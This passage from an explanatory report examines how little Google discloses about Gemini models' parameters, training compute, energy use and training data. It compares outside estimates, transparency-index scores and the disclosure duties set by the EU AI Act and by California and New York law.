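There is less evidence for the models after Ultra. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from benchmark scores alone. If that estimate is off by a factor of 2.2, the average error in Epoch's tests, the true figure could be as low as 7 × 10^24 or as high as 3.5 × 10^25. The low figure is about the same as the leaked estimate for PaLM 2.

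Epoch gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes both in a list of 33 models that it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP, a threshold used in European AI law. It included them because they performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had ample hardware. Epoch declined to estimate 2.0 Pro's compute from benchmark scores because the model came out later than the models used to fit the curves. Training methods had improved since then, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

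Gemini 2.5 Pro poses a different problem because it is a reasoning model. It does extra computation while answering, which raises its scores without any change in training compute. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, can also raise scores a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its reasoning model o3 at predicting text after the first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 only 137. A curve fitted to ordinary models would probably overestimate o3's training compute.

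Epoch AI's list dates from mid-2025, before Gemini 3 Pro, and the latest Gemini language model on it is 2.5 Pro. Elsewhere, Epoch names Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. This does not show that xAI reached that scale before Google, because Epoch could estimate Grok-3's compute from xAI's statements and known hardware, while Gemini models without an estimate are left out of the count.

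In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that a custom Gemini model for Apple's voice assistant, Siri, had 1.2 trillion parameters. Because the model was custom, the figure is not evidence of the size of Gemini 3 Pro, which came out the same month. The figure is also a poor guide to training compute, because the formula counts only active parameters. If the model had the same proportion of active parameters as Gemma's 26B version, only about 180 billion of the 1.2 trillion would count.

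### Anthropic's statement about outside estimates

Outsiders rarely learn how accurate their estimates of a closed model were. Anthropic provided a partial check in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan was also lead author on the 2020 paper that introduced the formula for training compute.

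Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute on the forum LessWrong, had put the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov lowered two of the guesses behind that estimate, cutting active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion and the ratio of tokens to parameters from 120 to 60. These changes reduce the estimate to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

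Nesov had reasoned from hardware and the cost of serving the model, so estimates imputed from benchmarks are not the only ones that tend to be too high. This is a reason to be cautious about the 77,000-chip figure for Gemini, because a company may own far more chips than it uses for one training run. It also supports Epoch's decision not to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Anthropic's disclosure does not show that Epoch's Gemini estimates are too high, or by how much. Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of one year's models, not figures for individual models, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out more than two years before any of them. There is also reason to expect Anthropic to differ from Google. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, though it could not see their data, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's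 *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If McCandlish is right, a Gemini model with the same test scores as a Claude model would have taken more compute to train.

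## Transparency audits, researchers' criticism and legal duties

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator records whether a company has disclosed a particular fact about its flagship model, such as its size or the energy used to train it. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, October 2023), scored ten companies and assessed Google on PaLM 2.

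Thirty-two of the original indicators cover the resources used to build a model, 33 cover the model itself and 35 cover its distribution and use. Two researchers score each indicator independently, settle any disagreement and send the scores to the company, which can contest them. Seven indicators concern compute: the amount used, the length of the training run, the type and number of chips, who owned them, energy use, carbon emissions and wider environmental effects. Parameter count is a separate indicator.

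PaLM 2 met one of the seven compute indicators. The team did not score the original PaLM, but Google had published the type, number and owner of the chips used to train it and how long they ran, so PaLM would probably have met at least three.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reused the same indicators in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, rewrote most of them.

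| Edition | Google's model | Google's total | Average total | Google on compute | Average on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PaLM 2 | 40 | 37 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 17% |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 47 | 58 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 51% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 40 | 1 of 9 (11%) | 26% |

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include new information. Six companies disclosed new information about training compute, and the average compute score tripled, but Google's did not change. Google gained points on subjects such as usage policy and data labour, while its score on training data fell from 20% to zero.

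Google's total fell by six points in 2025, but the two years' totals are not directly comparable because the indicators changed. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged, and they made several indicators stricter. Two of the three highest scorers of 2024 also dropped out, and the newcomers included xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. The changes in indicators and companies account for some of the fall in the average. Google's compute result is easier to compare across the years because the compute indicators cover much the same subject matter.

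Google earned its only compute point in 2025 for disclosing that it provides its own compute. Yes-or-no scoring also hides some differences in how much is disclosed. Google told the researchers that it had trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, but it earned no point for hardware because it did not say how many pods. It disclosed less about the hardware for Gemini 3 Pro.

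The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company earns the carbon point by publishing its emissions, however high they are. Kevin Klyman, one of the research team's leaders, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, the team had settled the scores by then, and Rishi Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### Google and its peers

Many other large developers disclose as little about compute as Google does. In 2025, Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each met one of the nine compute indicators, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney met none. Meta met two and DeepSeek met four. Google scored zero on basic facts about the model itself, including its size, as did Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI.

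IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest total in any edition. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, met all nine compute indicators and were the only two of the 13 companies to publish the compute used for their final training run.

IBM and Writer both train much smaller models than Google does. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Even the lower estimate for training Gemini 1.0 Ultra is $30 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. IBM and Writer show that a company can publish these figures and stay in business, but they have less to lose from doing so than a company competing to build the most capable model.

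Smaller developers sometimes stop publishing as well. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported training compute of 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of PaLM's, and gave energy and carbon figures. A year later, it reported none of the three for the newer model the index covered. Google had made much the same change between PaLM and PaLM 2.

Published figures let readers catch mistakes. In 2024 the company Writer reported running 1,024 chips for 74 days, which comes to about 1.8 million chip-hours, but it gave the total as 910,000. Outsiders could not catch a similar mistake in Google's internal accounts of Gemini.

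### Reproducing and comparing results

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a senior scientist at Google Research, resigned in February 2023 over the company's lack of transparency, according to CNBC. The PaLM 2 report came out three months later, so it cannot have prompted the resignation. Jeff Dean also reportedly told researchers to hold back papers that February.

Bommasani and colleagues criticized the whole industry, arguing that science, public accountability and effective regulation all depend on transparency. In DeepMind's own scientific research, for example, Hoffmann and colleagues could show that Chinchilla's design was better than Gopher's because both models had been trained with the same compute. But when a new Gemini model beats a rival on a test, readers do not know whether Google found a better method or paid for a larger training run.

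Outsiders also cannot tell how much of a model's score comes from memorizing test questions it saw during training. No company in the 2025 index, Google included, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests.

Size and compute figures would be more useful for comparing models than for reproducing them. Rebuilding PaLM would have required its training data and thousands of chips, in addition to the published parameter and token counts. A researcher trying to repeat a published Gemini result would find the test prompts more useful than the number of parameters.

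Google's main reply is that disclosure would help its competitors. It gives its fullest explanation in its answers to the 2025 index, which Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, records in its *Google Transparency Report*. Google wrote that compute and parameter figures, combined with details of architecture and data, could give competitors "an idea of our proprietary approach". It also said that the figures could help "bad actors" and expose vulnerabilities through reverse engineering, a security argument it had not made in its 2023 statements.

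The commercial argument for withholding training compute is reasonable, because rivals could combine the figure with Gemini's public test scores to see how efficiently Google trains its models. They can now only estimate this. The index requires only one significant figure, but even that would be far more precise than Epoch AI's estimates.

The security argument for withholding training compute is weaker. In explaining why it withholds details of its training data, Google said that attackers who know a model's sources can plant harmful material in them. It described no comparable attack that depends on knowing a model's training compute.

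### Energy and carbon

Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Google, disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models. Meta, a competitor of similar size, reported that training its flagship model emitted 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the same generation of chip as PaLM, so outsiders can calculate how much the missing data matters. If each chip drew the 378.5 watts that Google measured for PaLM, training would have used about 15,600 megawatt-hours with 57,344 chips running for 30 days, or about 126,000 with 77,000 chips running for 180 days. Ultra may therefore have used five to forty times as much electricity as PaLM, excluding cooling and other overhead.

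Google told Stanford CRFM that precise and consistent measurement of training energy across different AI systems was "not technically feasible yet", and that no standard method existed. That is a fair reason for caution in ranking companies, which may count different things, but it doesn't explain why Google gives no figure at all. A company can meet the index's requirement with a rough estimate if it explains its method, and Google published enough about PaLM for outsiders to estimate that model's training energy.

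In August 2025 Google published an estimate that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water. These figures cover inference (running a finished model) but exclude training.

Customers can use Google's per-prompt figures for Gemini to judge the impact of a typical request, but the figures do not resolve the criticism about training. Wan and colleagues make the same point about per-prompt figures in general. PaLM's training used roughly as much electricity as 13 billion prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each. To work out how much training adds to the footprint of a Gemini prompt, an outsider would need the energy used in training and the number of prompts the model answers over its lifetime. A median is also a poor basis for estimating total energy use, because a small share of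 very long requests could account for much of it.

### Policy based on compute

Lawmakers have begun to use training compute to decide which models need closer supervision. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

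Researchers, journalists and members of parliament have to rely on estimates to tell which models the rule covers. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

Google told Stanford CRFM that total compute "may be an increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks, because developers are learning to do more with less compute. The Chinchilla result supports that view. The Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. But as long as the law uses compute, people need the figure to check how well the law is working or to show that the threshold is a bad one.

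A related reply is that safety evaluations matter more than model size or training compute. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack gives more direct evidence of danger than counting the operations used to train it. Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to disclosing safety evaluations instead of compute. In 2025 they disclosed nothing about compute that the index counted, but met three of its five risk indicators. Google met only one of the five for Gemini 2.5. According to Wan and colleagues, it was not among the four companies that evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, whose model card came out with the model and included dangerous-capability tests.

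### What Google must tell European regulators

The AI Act gives the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, access to most of what Google keeps from the public. A provider must keep technical documentation and supply it on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation includes the number of parameters, the computation used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Google must therefore be able to give the regulator a kind of figure it declined to give the Stanford researchers.

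Under the EU AI Act, businesses that build a model into their own products also have a right to the information listed in Annex XII, which includes the parameter count. However, the Act protects trade secrets when this information is shared, and requires regulators to keep what they receive confidential.

These duties apply to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office gained its investigative and enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Gemini 2.5 and its predecessors are in that group.

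Nothing in this regime requires Google to publish a model's size or training compute. Google has signed the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, but the Code only encourages companies to consider making some of their documentation public. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's inclusion on that list would suggest that its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but would not show by how much.

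### Google's public summary of training content

Every provider must publish a summary of the content used to train its model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. In December 2025, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an opinion piece from the digital policy group Open Future, complained that Google had described the training content only very briefly in Gemini 3 Pro's model card. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had still not published a summary in the required form.

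Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July, a month before enforcement began. It covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and follows the Commission's template, which has no field for parameters or compute. The template offers three boxes for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

The middle box's upper limit is ten thousand times its lower limit. PaLM's 780 billion tokens and the 3.6 trillion in the PaLM 2 leak would both fall within it. The top box, which OpenAI ticked in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, has no upper limit, so even someone who knew a model's active parameter count could use that answer to calculate only a minimum for its training compute.

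Google's written answers are just as broad. The template asks for a list of large public datasets, but Google named none and wrote that they came from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It gave the same description when asked for the most relevant website domains. It used nearly identical wording in its public summary for Gemma 4, dated 31 July 2026, so its greater openness about Gemma's size and design does not extend to the data.

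The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*. Both Google summaries receive C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. OpenAI's receive C+ and D+, and most of Anthropic's receive C and D+. Pleias, a developer of open models, received A+ on both for one of its summaries, so the template allows a much fuller answer than Google gave.

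The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The list is preliminary and may be too long, because it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names as part of the family its July summary covers. The AI Office is investigating whether companies' summaries comply with the law.

### California and New York

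American state laws require less disclosure about model size and training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. When they release such a model, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require developers to publish parameter counts or training compute.

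If this law required a company to publish a report on a model, the report would show that the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But companies can also publish similar reports voluntarily, so a report alone does little to show that a model passed that threshold. Another Californian law requires developers to describe their training data, including the number of data points, but they can give that number as a general range.

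New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to determine which models it covers. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but they do not have to disclose their models' size or training compute.
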